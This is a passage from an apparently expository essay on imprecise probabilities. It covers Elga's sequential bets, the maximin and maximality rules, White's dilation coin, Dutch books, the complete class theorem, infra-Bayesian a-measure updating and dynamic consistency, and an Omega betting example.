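If she applies the maximin rule to each bet on its own, she refuses A and then B, because each has a minimum expected value of −2.5, which is less than the 0 she gets by refusing. If she applies it to the four plans, she accepts both bets. Under maximality, each bet is optional when taken on its own, so she may refuse both. Among the four plans, however, maximality rules out refusing both, because accepting both has a higher expected value under every distribution. It permits the other three plans because each is best for some values of p. Accepting only A is best when p is below 0.4, accepting only B is best when p is above 0.6, and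 accepting both is best in between. Much of the dispute is about whether a defender of credal sets is entitled to evaluate plans instead of single bets.

### Elga's case against the rules

Elga goes through the rules that such a defender might offer. Some, such as maximality and E-admissibility applied to one bet at a time, let the agent accept or refuse each bet as she likes. Elga thinks it is absurd that these rules let her refuse both. He admits that he has no further argument for this, and asks the reader to picture someone who cares only about money, knows in advance that both bets will be offered, and still refuses both.

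A stricter rule would have her bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the interval, here 0.5. She would then accept both bets. She would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $50. If her evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see how it could support that exact price. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) acknowledges another fault, found by Sarah Moss. An agent who follows the midpoint rule may not bet like any precise Bayesian. For example, if an urn holds red, black and white balls in completely unknown proportions, the midpoint for each colour is 0.5, and the three midpoints add up to 1.5 rather than 1.

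The midpoint rule does have one advantage over maximality. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that maximality's verdict can flip when the edge of the set moves slightly. If the lower end of the interval for H moves from 0.39 to 0.41, accepting bet B on its own goes from optional to required, even though the midpoint barely moves.

Elga also considers a rule under which acting changes the agent's beliefs. When the agent refuses bet A, she drops every distribution that favoured accepting it. Her interval for H shrinks to 0.6 to 0.7, so she accepts B. Elga objects that her evidence about H has not changed. Under this rule, someone undecided about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.

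One remaining proposal is that an agent who refuses A must at the same time plan to accept B, and then keep to the plan. The other is that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and now considers B. In another, B is the only bet anyone offers her. Accepting B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, as does refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one and permit her to refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan costs her no money, he finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

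### Looking ahead with the maximin rule

Elga's 2010 paper counted Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule among those that let the agent refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld argued to Elga in correspondence that this was a mistake, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed it independently. The agent knows that she will be offered bet B after bet A, and how she will respond. If she has accepted A, accepting B gives her 5 for certain and refusing it has a lower expectation of −2.5, so she will accept. If she has refused A, accepting B has a lower expectation of −2.5 and refusing it gives her 0, so she will refuse. Her decision about A is therefore a choice between a sure 5 and a sure 0, and she accepts. Elga concedes that his argument does not work against this rule.

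According to this reply, some acceptable rules for credal sets do not let the agent refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the reply works whatever interval she has for H. The proof assumes that she knows her own credal set, remembers what she chose, and is certain that she will choose rationally and that her opinion of H will not change. If the interval lies wholly above 0.4, she will accept B after refusing A. Otherwise, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0 and accepting A has a lower expectation of at least 5, so she accepts A. Chandler points out that Elga gave no reason to require anything of agents who lack this self-knowledge.

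Maximality and E-admissibility fail even with such knowledge. Both rules let her accept or refuse B whatever she decides about A, so she cannot work out what she will do. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse B in either case. At p = 0.7, refusing A is then worth half of 7.5, or 3.75, and accepting A is worth the average of 5 and −2.5, or 1.25. Refusing A is therefore best at p = 0.7, so both rules permit it. She may then refuse B, which is best at p = 0.3, even though no single distribution justifies both refusals.

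Elga's objection about Sally does not apply to maximin, because a maximin agent refuses B whether she has just refused A or was never offered it. She does treat B differently if she already holds A. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, defends this on the ground that accepting B is risky by itself but safe alongside A. B adds the same amounts to her wealth whether or not she holds A. For a precise Bayesian, only those amounts matter, because the expected value of two bets is the sum of their expected values. Lower expectations do not add up this way, since each bet has a lower expectation of −2.5 while the pair has one of 5.

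The rule causes a problem when an observation comes between the agent's choices. Elga notes that a maximin agent will then sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani objects to the reply itself, arguing that an agent with imprecise probabilities bets in an unstable and therefore unpredictable way. If so, the agent cannot foresee her response to B, and any defence that relies on her foresight fails, whichever rule it uses. This is a serious objection for people whose evidence doesn't settle how they will bet. It seems weaker for a machine that computes lower expectations from a fixed set, since it would bet the same way every time.

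### Whether refusing both is a mistake

Other philosophers reject Elga's main premise. Isaac Levi accepted that his theory lets an agent refuse both bets, and held that nothing obliges her to use the same distribution in two separate decisions. Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would not take either side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2, and Seidenfeld replied that cowards may be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequential choice are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rule may legitimately permit the agent to refuse both.

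As Chandler explains, Elga's premise does not follow from the uncontroversial principle that nobody should choose an option when another is better in every state. The agent first chooses whether to accept A, and later whether to accept B, so she never chooses between accepting both bets and refusing both. Being able to bind oneself to a sequence of choices is convenient, but rationality does not require it.

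Even so, refusing both bets is a failure by the agent's own standards, because it has lower expected utility than accepting both under every distribution in her set. She can easily avoid this if she uses maximality and makes a habit of keeping to her plan whenever maximality permits the planned option. If she refuses A while planning to accept B, she then accepts B, which maximality permits anyway. Keeping the plan never requires her to choose an option she thinks is worse. Elga is right that this does not show she is *required* to keep it, but it does show that an agent with a credal set and a permissive rule need not refuse both bets.

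Some authors have looked for other solutions. Moss compares the two bets to moral dilemmas to explain why people's intuitions about them conflict, and Rohan Sud and Susanna Rinard each propose a new decision theory for sets of probabilities. According to Seamus Bradley, all three proposals have difficulty with a version of the Ellsberg choices.

### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Elga calls his argument a variant of the Dutch book argument, an older defence of precise probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who accepts them all. Suppose someone will pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both for $120 and later pays out $100 whether or not it rains. To avoid such losses, she must set prices for the two tickets that add up to $100, just as the probabilities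 of rain and no rain add up to 1.

This conclusion depends on her having one price for each ticket. On Walley's betting interpretation, an agent with an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 for rain pays at most $30 for either ticket and sells neither for less than $70. A bookmaker who sells her both receives at most $60 and must pay out $100. If he buys both from her, he pays at least $140 for tickets worth $100. She therefore avoids a sure loss without having a single probability for rain. The argument supports precision only if we also assume that a rational agent must be willing to take one side of every bet. Advocates of credal sets deny this, because they think someone who has suspended judgement may decline both sides.

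*On expected utility, part 4* discusses two more theorems that people use to defend the probabilities in expected utility theory. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of plausibility. It is about belief, but it assumes that each degree is a single number, which advocates of credal sets dispute.

The complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald, is about policies. Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent may randomize between policies. Let $u_\omega(\pi)$ be the expected utility of policy π if the true state is ω. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorem is that for every admissible policy π there is a prior p such that, for every available policy π′,

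$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,u_\omega(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,u_\omega(\pi').$$

The proof separates two convex sets. The first contains the lists of payoffs the agent can achieve, and it is convex because she may randomize. The second contains the lists that are better than π's in every state. The two sets do not overlap, so a hyperplane separates them. Its normal vector gives each state a nonnegative weight, and these weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are the prior. Conversely, any policy that is best under a prior giving every state positive probability is admissible.

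The theorem needs no axioms about preferences between imaginary lotteries, only that one shouldn't adopt a policy when another does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) therefore presents it as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory. Applied to Elga's bets, the theorem rules out refusing both and implies that each of the other plans is best under some prior. Accepting both is best under any p from 0.4 to 0.6. The maximin agent who looks ahead accepts both, so she satisfies the theorem here, even though her interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and she never settled on a number within it.

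### An exchange about priors and betting odds

In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni asked users of the discussion forum LessWrong why they did not endorse imprecise probabilities, or did not endorse maximality as the rule for using them. One critic replied that the purpose of a prior is to represent uncertainty when evidence is missing, so it is no objection that the evidence fails to "warrant" a precise number. The critic's example was a coin of unknown bias. An agent can represent this ignorance with a prior over the possible biases, so that each toss changes the probability of heads on the next. A distribution that treats the tosses as independent cannot represent it, because it commits the agent to expecting heads at a particular frequency.

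This is a good answer to the claim that a single distribution cannot express ignorance of a coin's bias, but it leaves open which prior over the biases she should have. As a harder case, DiGiovanni asked for the critic's prior that a superintelligence originating on Earth will, in 1,000 years, have values close to those of people alive today, and for a reason to think that this number alone represented what the critic knew. The critic gave no number and said that the two had reached a disagreement about the burden of proof. Another participant proposed giving one probability along with an estimate of how far eight more hours of thought would move it. DiGiovanni answered that an agent may be just as unsure which of these higher-order probabilities to endorse.

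The critic who defended priors nonetheless came to think that sets of probabilities are natural where the environment contains an adversary or where one wants a worst-case guarantee, and cited infra-Bayesianism as the example. One can therefore reject the argument from evidence and still use credal sets because the resulting agent performs well.

A participant who posts as Kaarel argued instead that expected utility maximization has strong arguments in its favour, including the complete class theorem, and that nothing comparable supports the alternatives. DiGiovanni replied that the theorem shows only that a good policy is consistent with some prior. Different priors lead to different policies, and the theorem gives an agent no basis for choosing a prior. When asked whether there was any proposition for which a single prior could not capture his betting odds, he denied that his beliefs are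 equivalent to his odds and said that betting odds are a decision he derives from his beliefs.

Kaarel also argued that if we take the maximin rule to rank options, its ranking is inconsistent with every prior. To illustrate this with Elga's bets, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets bet A or bet B. This gamble has an expected value of 2.5 whatever the probability of H, so its lower expectation is also 2.5. If we add $1 to every payoff in A and B, each bet then has a lower expectation of −1.5, so the maximin rule ranks the coin flip between the original bets above both improved bets. No single prior can produce this ranking, because under any prior the coin flip is worth the average of A and B, which is at most the value of the better bet and so less than the value of its improved version.

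DiGiovanni's answer concerned only choices. He claimed that if the set is convex and the agent may randomize, a related rule, which minimizes the greatest regret, always selects an option that is best under some distribution in the set. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available. Kaarel thought this could be proved for a single decision, but maintained that neither that rule nor maximin fits a prior when we treat it as a complete ranking or apply it at each step of a sequence. In the example, an agent who can randomize can also toss a coin between the two improved bets. She chooses this because its expected value is 3.5 whatever the probability of the proposition. A precise Bayesian with p = 0.5 could make the same choice, but the two agents would still rank the rejected options differently. Whether this matters depends on whether one wants a theory of what to choose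 or a theory of how good each option is.

### From choices back to beliefs

Elga's bets, the Dutch book argument, the complete class theorem and Kaarel's coin flip are all about choice. To conclude that rational beliefs are precise, Elga also needs the premise that a rational state of belief comes with an acceptable rule for acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this premise. Following Bradley and Steele, it compares credal sets with goods that nobody can rank. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music might give up a law job for a job in music, then give that up for a law job slightly worse than the first. Each move is reasonable, but she ends up worse off than she began. Few people would infer from this that every pair of careers must have an exact ranking, and the inference from the two bets to precise beliefs has the same form.

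Theorems that start from choices have a related limitation. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* discusses a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988 and notes that the theorem reconstructs a complete ranking from the options an agent finds acceptable. If she would accept either of two options, the ranking counts them as equally good, though she may be unable to compare them. More choices can sometimes reveal the difference. If she were indifferent between taking bet A and refusing it, she would take it once a dollar was added. But if her probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7, the improved bet has an expected value between −$1.50 and $8.50, and she may still refuse it.

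Not every reading of the set allows this separation of belief from choice. If the set is a state of belief with causes and effects of its own, as DiGiovanni assumes, a bad decision rule is a reason to change the rule. For Walley, the set summarizes the agent's dispositions to bet, so if those dispositions are irrational, there is no separate belief to defend. His best reply is that they are not irrational. An agent with this interval would pay up to $5 for the two bets as a package. She goes wrong only if she considers each offer separately.

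Inferring beliefs from choices still has practical consequences. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper, Grilo (2026) agrees with Elga and on that basis dismisses an argument that nobody has an impartial, altruistic reason to prefer any action to another. That argument relies on imprecise probabilities, which DiGiovanni combines with maximality. Someone could keep the imprecise probabilities and resist the conclusion by replacing maximality with the maximin rule. Kaarel objected that under maximin, with a wide enough set of probabilities, every action looks terrible and the agent ends up picking the least catastrophic one.

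## A coin toss that makes belief less definite, and what learning means for a set

Elga's bets cause trouble for credal sets even though the agent learns nothing between one bet and the next. In a puzzle that the philosopher Roger White published in 2010, she does learn something, and it makes her opinion less definite. The puzzle uses a fair coin and a proposition p about which she knows nothing. Someone who knows whether p is true writes "p" on one side of the coin and "not-p" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that she can't tell which side is which, and tosses the coin. It lands with "p" facing up.

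If p is true, "p" is on the heads side and the coin has landed heads. If p is false, "p" is on the tails side and the coin has landed tails. Once she sees "p", then, heads is true exactly when p is. Let q be the probability that one distribution in her set gives to p. Before the toss every distribution gives heads a probability of 1/2, independently of p, so the probability of seeing "p" is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. Conditioning gives

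$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{“p” up}) = \frac{q/2}{1/2} = q, \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{“not-p” up}) = 1 - q.$$

Since she knows nothing about p, q can be anything from 0 to 1. Her probability for heads therefore changes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and it would have done the same if the coin had shown "not-p". Statisticians call it dilation when the interval for a proposition widens whatever the result of an experiment. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993, and Levi and Seidenfeld had described an example to the statistician I. J. Good decades earlier.

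### White's objection and the replies

White thinks dilation shows that credal sets are a bad model of rational belief. The face that lands up seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads, because the agent has no idea whether p is true. He also argues that dilation violates the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, it requires an agent's present degree of belief to match the one she expects to have in the future. Here she knows that her interval for heads will soon be 0 to 1 whatever she sees, so the principle requires it to be 0 to 1 already, even though she knows the coin is fair.

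Joyce and others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, that the interval for heads only summarizes her belief. The belief itself is the set of distributions, and the set after "p" is different from the set after "not-p". Heads is equivalent to p in the first set and to not-p in the second, so later learning that p is true would make her certain of heads in the first case and of tails in the second. Each distribution also satisfies Reflection by itself, since its probabilities for heads after the two results, q and 1 − q, average to 1/2.

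Joyce's picture also answers the charge of irrelevance. The face that lands up is irrelevant to heads only for a distribution with q = 1/2. Someone nearly certain of p should treat seeing "p" as strong evidence of heads, and someone nearly certain that p is false should treat it as strong evidence of tails. Committee members with this range of opinions would agree about heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, without any of them reasoning badly. But Levi and the precise Bayesians already disagreed about whether one person can reasonably be in the committee's position, so this reply will persuade only those who already accept that one person can.

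Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, point out that dilation cannot happen if the agent knows that the proposition is stochastically independent of every possible result, meaning that under every distribution in her set, learning the result leaves the proposition's probability unchanged. In White's puzzle, heads is independent of p but not of the face that lands up. They add that theories of imprecise probability have several notions of independence, which coincide when the set contains only one distribution. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that some of the general conditions Pedersen and Wheeler gave for dilation are false. *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* gives a later characterization and acknowledges their example. The point about White's coin does not depend on those conditions, because it follows from the definition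 of independence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart and Titelbaum (2015) suggest that dilation feels strange because it involves learning that two propositions are either both true or both false, which people find unintuitive even with precise probabilities. Gong and Meng (2017) attribute dilation to a badly specified statistical inference rather than to imprecise probability as such.

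How strange dilation looks also depends on what the set stands for. If it lists candidates for one correct probability, the widening makes sense, because once "p" is showing, how the coin landed depends entirely on a fact she knows nothing about. The change is harder to accept on Walley's betting interpretation. Before the toss, she would pay about 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, or sell one for about the same price. Afterwards, she would neither buy nor sell at any price between 0 and 1, though she has learned nothing that she can recognize as favouring heads or tails. Dilation is another reason not to measure evidence by the width of an interval, since here an observation has widened it.

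### A bet that she wants and then refuses

The replies to White are fairly good as answers about belief, but they do less to help an agent who has to act. Suppose she can bet on the toss, winning 10 on heads and losing 8 on tails. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 5 − 4 = 1 under every distribution in her set. If she sees "p" before deciding, the bet is worth 10q − 8(1 − q) = 18q − 8, which is −8 when q is 0. If she sees "not-p", it is worth 10 − 18q, which is −8 when q is 1. An agent who conditions each distribution and then applies the maximin rule refuses the bet in both cases.

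Her plans look different when she evaluates them before the toss. Each face has probability 1/2, so accepting after "p" adds half of 18q − 8, which is 9q − 4, to a plan's value. Accepting after "not-p" adds 5 − 9q.

| Plan | Value | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever face shows | (9q − 4) + (5 − 9q) = 1 | 1 |
| Accept only after "p" | 9q − 4 | −4 |
| Accept only after "not-p" | 5 − 9q | −4 |
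| Refuse whichever face shows | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to accept whichever face shows. But she abandons the plan once she sees the coin, whichever face it shows, and gets 0. This is worse than the plan's expected value of 1 under every distribution she started with. Joyce's distinction between the two sets does not prevent this, because the maximin rule gives −8 for both.

If she can foresee her refusal, she will avoid looking at the coin. Betting before she looks is worth 1 and looking first is worth 0, so she would pay any fee below 1 to bet without looking. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler discuss the charge that dilation conflicts with what they call Good's Principle, that one should always delay a decision to learn the result of a relevant experiment if the result is free. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, free information has positive expected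 value for a precise Bayesian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Bradley and Steele (2016) that part of this result still holds for sets of probabilities.

The trouble comes from combining conditioning with maximin. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) compares two ways of solving a sequence of decisions. One evaluates complete plans against each other. The other, backward induction, starts with the last decisions, discards the options the rule forbids there, and works back to the start. Huntley and Troffaes proved that, if every distribution gives every state a positive probability, the two methods leave the same plans under maximality and under E-admissibility. Under maximin they can disagree, and backward induction can select a plan inferior to one it discarded. This happens with White's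 coin if q runs from 0.01 to 0.99, because backward induction with maximin selects refusal after either face.

Whichever face the coin shows, maximality permits her to accept or refuse. The only complete plan it rules out is refusing in both cases, because accepting in both is better for every q. As with Elga's bets, she can avoid the bad plan by choosing a better one at the start and keeping to it.

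### Keeping the value of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the maximin rule and changes what the agent carries forward from an observation. When she sees "p", she does not simply replace each distribution with its conditional version. She keeps the probabilities of the states that are still possible and does not scale them up to total 1. She also writes down what her plan would have contributed had the coin shown "not-p". For the distribution with a given q, this leaves

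- a weight of q/2 on heads and (1 − q)/2 on tails;
- the number 5 − 9q, the contribution from accepting after "not-p".

If she now accepts, the first part contributes 9q − 4, and adding the second gives 1 whatever q is. If she refuses, the first part contributes 0 and the total is 5 − 9q, which is −4 when q is 1. The lower expectation is therefore 1 for accepting and −4 for refusing, so she keeps to her plan. The calculation after "not-p" gives the same result with the two terms exchanged. She no longer has a reason to avoid looking, because she will accept whatever she sees.

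Each such pair is an a-measure, short for affine measure. It consists of a measure m, which gives every state a nonnegative weight but need not total 1, and a number b for the value obtained elsewhere. The agent values an option f by its worst case over the set B of pairs:

$$\underline{E}_B(f) = \min_{(m,b)\in B}\Big[\sum_\omega m(\omega) f(\omega) + b\Big].$$

An ordinary credal set is the case where every m totals 1 and every b is 0. The official definition also requires b to be nonnegative, which Kosoy and Appel ensure by rescaling utilities to lie between 0 and 1. In the example, 5 − 9q can be negative, but adding 8 to every payoff, including the payoff for refusing, would prevent this without changing any choice.

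In White's puzzle every distribution gives "p" the same probability, so leaving the weights unscaled makes no difference. It matters when some distributions gave the observation a higher probability than others. Suppose the set is generated by two distributions, P₁, which gave the observation a probability of 0.5, and P₂, which gave it 0.01. The agent must now choose between option X, with a conditional expected value of 10 under P₁ and 0 under P₂, and option Y, worth 4 under both. She would have received 6 if she had observed anything else.

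| What she keeps | X under P₁ | X under P₂ | Y under P₁ | Y under P₂ | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distributions | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Y |
| Weights only | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 | Y |
| Weights and value elsewhere | 8 | 5.94 | 5 | 5.98 | X |

Conditioning each distribution separately ignores that P₁ gave the observation fifty times the probability P₂ did. Keeping only the weights is worse, because shrinking P₂'s payoffs towards 0 makes it more likely to be the worst case. When the value from the other branch is included, P₂ has little influence on the choice, because almost all of its value comes from that branch and X and Y differ by only 0.04 under P₂. X is also the option she would have planned to choose at the start.

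The extra number helps with another difficulty about learning. If the agent gives p the whole range from 0 to 1, inconclusive evidence leaves the range unchanged. A distribution that starts at 0 stays at 0, one that starts at 1 stays at 1, and those in between still fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia and traces it to Levi. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and observed that a slightly narrower set can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard concludes that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

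Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time, whether or not p is true, reports that p is true, and the agent may bet 1 at even odds that he is right. After conditioning, the bet could still be worth −1, so a maximin agent refuses it, and she would also refuse if he had reported that p is false. But the policy of betting on whatever he reports is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for every prior probability q of p. The case where he reports that p is true contributes q − 0.2 to that value, and the case where he reports that p is false contributes 0.8 − q. An agent who counts both cases follows the witness. Her range of probabilities for p is as wide as before, but her learning shows up in how her policy responds to evidence.

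### Why the update is dynamically consistent

Kosoy and Appel required their update to satisfy dynamic consistency. Take two policies that differ only in what they do after some observation E. If one looks better than the other once the agent has observed E and updated, it must also have looked better at the start. The proof is short. Let f be what a policy pays if E occurs and g what it pays otherwise. Starting from a credal set $\mathcal{M}$, the policy is worth

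$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{M}}\Big[\sum_{\omega\in E}P(\omega)f(\omega) + \sum_{\omega\notin E}P(\omega)g(\omega)\Big].$$

After E, the agent's a-measures have the weights P(ω) for the states in E, and b is the second sum. The lowest total she calculates for f is therefore the number she calculated for the whole policy at the start. If f beats an alternative after E, then f with g beat that alternative with g before E. The full theory then rescales the set to a standard size, which doesn't change the ranking because it shifts and multiplies every total in the same way.

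A precise Bayesian gets this result by conditioning alone. She has only one pair, so b adds the same amount to every option, and dividing the weights by the probability of E does not change which option is best. With several pairs, b can differ between pairs and so can affect which pair is the worst case.

Kosoy credits the rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who stated it as a change in an agent's ranking of actions, without using a-measures.

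The result guarantees only that the agent keeps to her plan, not that the plan is good. If she has decided to refuse the bet after "not-p", then b is 0 for every q and accepting after "p" has a lower expectation of −4, so she refuses after "p" too. To get the 1, she has to compare whole policies before the toss, or at least work out what the best policy would do in the branch that did not happen.

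### Whether the updated state is still a belief

The drawback of the repair is that what the agent carries forward depends on more than her evidence. Suppose two people have the same set of probabilities, see the same "p", and are offered the same bet on heads, but only the first would also have been offered the bet after "not-p". The first accepts and the second refuses, because the second has no number to add to 9q − 4. Two people who differ only in how much they value money would also have different values of b. A precise Bayesian's conditional probabilities do not depend on what she wants or on what she would have been offered in other circumstances.

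Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this kind of dependence in the fee example, where an agent chose differently because of a payoff she could no longer receive. White's coin produces a more extreme case. Take the agent who planned to accept after both faces, and let an option pay x on heads and y on tails, with both payoffs between −8 and 10. After "p" its value to her is the minimum over q of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,qx + (1-q)y\,] + 5 - 9q.$$

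Since x − y is at most 18, raising q never increases this expression, so its minimum is at q = 1. There it equals x/2 − 4, which does not depend on the payoff on tails. She therefore ranks these options as though she were certain that the coin had landed heads. The calculation after "not-p" also gives x/2 − 4.

If someone unexpectedly offered her 9 for sure in place of the bet, she would turn it down, since the 9 would be worth 0.5 to her and the bet is worth 1. This is because, if p is certain, the bet she planned to take after "not-p" would have been sure to lose 8, and winning on heads now makes up for that in the average. Had she foreseen the offer, she would have planned to take the 9 after "p" and refuse the bet after "not-p", a plan worth 4.5. But nobody who knows how the coin works should be certain of heads whichever face shows, so her updated state is a poor guide to what she thinks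 about the coin. Kosoy and Appel also wanted their theory to treat two sets as the same hypothesis when no relevant choice could distinguish them. By that standard, her state after the toss is certainty of heads.

In a summary of the theory, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the unnormalized weights measure how much the agent *cares* about each hypothesis, rather than how likely it is. In the example with X and Y, the agent comes to care much less about P₂ after seeing something that was nearly impossible under P₂. This reading explains why the weights need not total 1 and why a hypothesis can reasonably lose influence without being refuted.

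However, the suggestion covers only half of the pair. In White's puzzle all the a-measures have a total weight of 1/2, so the agent cares equally about every value of q, and b accounts for the whole effect. But b is an amount of value, not a probability or a degree of caring. And if the weights express caring, evidence controls it more strictly than it usually controls what an agent cares about, because an observation changes the weights exactly in proportion to how well each distribution predicted it.

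It seems better to separate the agent's belief from the record she needs to carry out her plan. After "p", her belief about heads is the dilated set, and Joyce's defence of that set still applies. The a-measures compactly store the policy's value so that she can keep making decisions without returning to the beginning. This preserves the idea that beliefs should be based on evidence, but it means that the theory updates a state of planning. A crisp infradistribution, which amounts to an ordinary credal set, can still be a claim about the world, but the agent's infradistribution after an observation need not be crisp. Someone who thinks that beliefs are just dispositions to choose will see no need for the separation, but must then say that the agent believes the coin landed heads.

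### Why an agent should listen to its earlier self

One reader of the theory used a variant of Kosoy and Appel's own example to question whether an agent should want dynamic consistency at all. The agent sees a fair coin land, then calls heads or tails. In one environment she gets 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. In the other she gets 0.5 after tails whatever she calls, and after heads she gets 1 for calling tails and 0.1 for calling heads. Always calling tails is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while calling what she sees is worth 1 and 0.3. The maximin plan is therefore always to call tails. But once the coin has landed heads, calling heads has the better worst case, 0.1 rather than 0. The reader did not see why the earlier ranking should be correct.

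Kosoy answered that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule. Because priors are subjective, one can ask why today's beliefs should fit yesterday's, and some people deny that they should. She finds it useful to ask what an agent would want if it could bind its successors, and notes that the guarantees one wants from a learning algorithm are stated from the point of view of the prior. She accepts that an earlier self sometimes has reason to trust its later reasoning more than its own. Her argument is a good reason to build a learning algorithm that keeps to its policy. It is a weaker defence of the update as a theory of belief, because an agent using Bayes' rule never has to consult payoffs in a branch that did not occur.

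Another objection concerned bounded agents, which have limited computing power. Such an agent may meet a situation its model of the world did not allow for, and may change the model irreversibly. The critic argued that the strongest case for dynamic consistency comes from Dutch books, which depend on the agent returning to a situation much like the one it started in, and that this doesn't happen when the model changes. People are not dynamically consistent either, and an AI system that has to learn what people value may need to represent that. He proposed looking for a weaker requirement, that an agent should not lose *too much* through inconsistency.

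Kosoy replied that she saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already satisfies the stronger one. She added that bounded agents can be dynamically consistent, depending on how bounded they are. A practical algorithm might still use a simplified update. She suspects that in some environments an agent could forget everything except the current state and lose very little. Appel was more receptive and said that relaxed versions would be extremely interesting if anyone found them.

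White's coin supports Kosoy to some extent. The agent loses by her own standards in a single toss, without returning to an earlier situation, and the remedy requires one extra number, b. But she can calculate b only because she knew before the toss what might happen and what she would do in each case. An agent that meets a possibility it had never considered has no earlier plan to follow and no value of b that accounts for it, so the theorem gives it no guidance. Even when b exists, calculating it requires evaluating every branch that did not occur, which could be far more work than choosing what to do next. Kosoy has since written that she is not sure the update rule was necessary for the theory's performance guarantees, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

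## A bettor facing a predictor, and the argument that a single prior is dogmatic

An agent can plan only for possibilities it has thought of. The founders of infra-Bayesianism expect every real agent to encounter possibilities it hasn't thought of, because the world is too complicated for any agent to describe fully. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to argue that this is a worse problem for a precise Bayesian than for an agent with a credal set.

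There are two yes-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, who can predict both the answers and how an opponent will bet, chooses one of the questions to ask. The opponent may bet yes, bet no or refuse. A right bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a precise Bayesian. He has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet affects neither. Let p be his probability for yes after he hears the question. Betting yes is then worth 1.1p − (1 − p) = 2.1p − 1, and betting no is worth 1.1 − 2.1p. These add up to 0.1, so the better bet is always worth at least $0.05, and Bob takes it.

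But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. If Bob would bet yes whichever question he is asked, he wins only when both answers are yes, which has a probability of 1/4. Any other pair of bets has the same probability of winning, so he averages 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475 a round.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution that makes the four combinations of answers equally likely, however Omega's choice of question is related to them. She applies the maximin rule to complete plans:

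| Plan | Lower expectation |
|---|---|
| Bet on whichever question Omega asks | −0.475 |
| Bet if Omega asks A, refuse B | −0.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 |

The middle plan does worst because Omega may ask A exactly when she would get it wrong. Ingrid refuses both questions and loses nothing.

Gelb uses the term "Dutch book" loosely for Bob's losses, which are not guaranteed. Bob wins a quarter of his bets, and after ten rounds he has about an 8% chance of being ahead. More importantly, a bookmaker needs to know only the prices at which someone will bet, while Omega also knows the answers. Losing money to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that Bob's probabilities are incoherent, though it does suggest that he should have thought about why Omega chose that question.

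### What Bob could do differently

Suppose Bob settles on a complete plan before Omega makes its prediction. He gives probability w to Omega predicting his plan and using it against him, and 1 − w to Omega picking a question at random. Any plan to bet on both questions is then worth

$$0.05\,(1-w) - 0.475\,w = 0.05 - 0.525\,w.$$

He refuses to bet if w is more than about 0.095. He is still a precise Bayesian with one prior, and he needs only some suspicion of Omega rather than a detailed model of it.

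Choosing the plan in advance matters. If Bob decides after hearing the question and considers only what his bet will cause, he always sees a profitable bet but never settles on one, even when he is certain that Omega has predicted him. Suppose he expects to bet yes. He infers that the answer is probably no, since Omega chose this question to beat him, so betting no looks worth 1.1 × 3/4 − 1/4 = $0.575. But if he expects to bet no, betting yes looks just as good. Comparing whole plans doesn't help if he thinks that Omega's choice is unrelated to his plan, because some plan to bet still looks worth at least $0.05.

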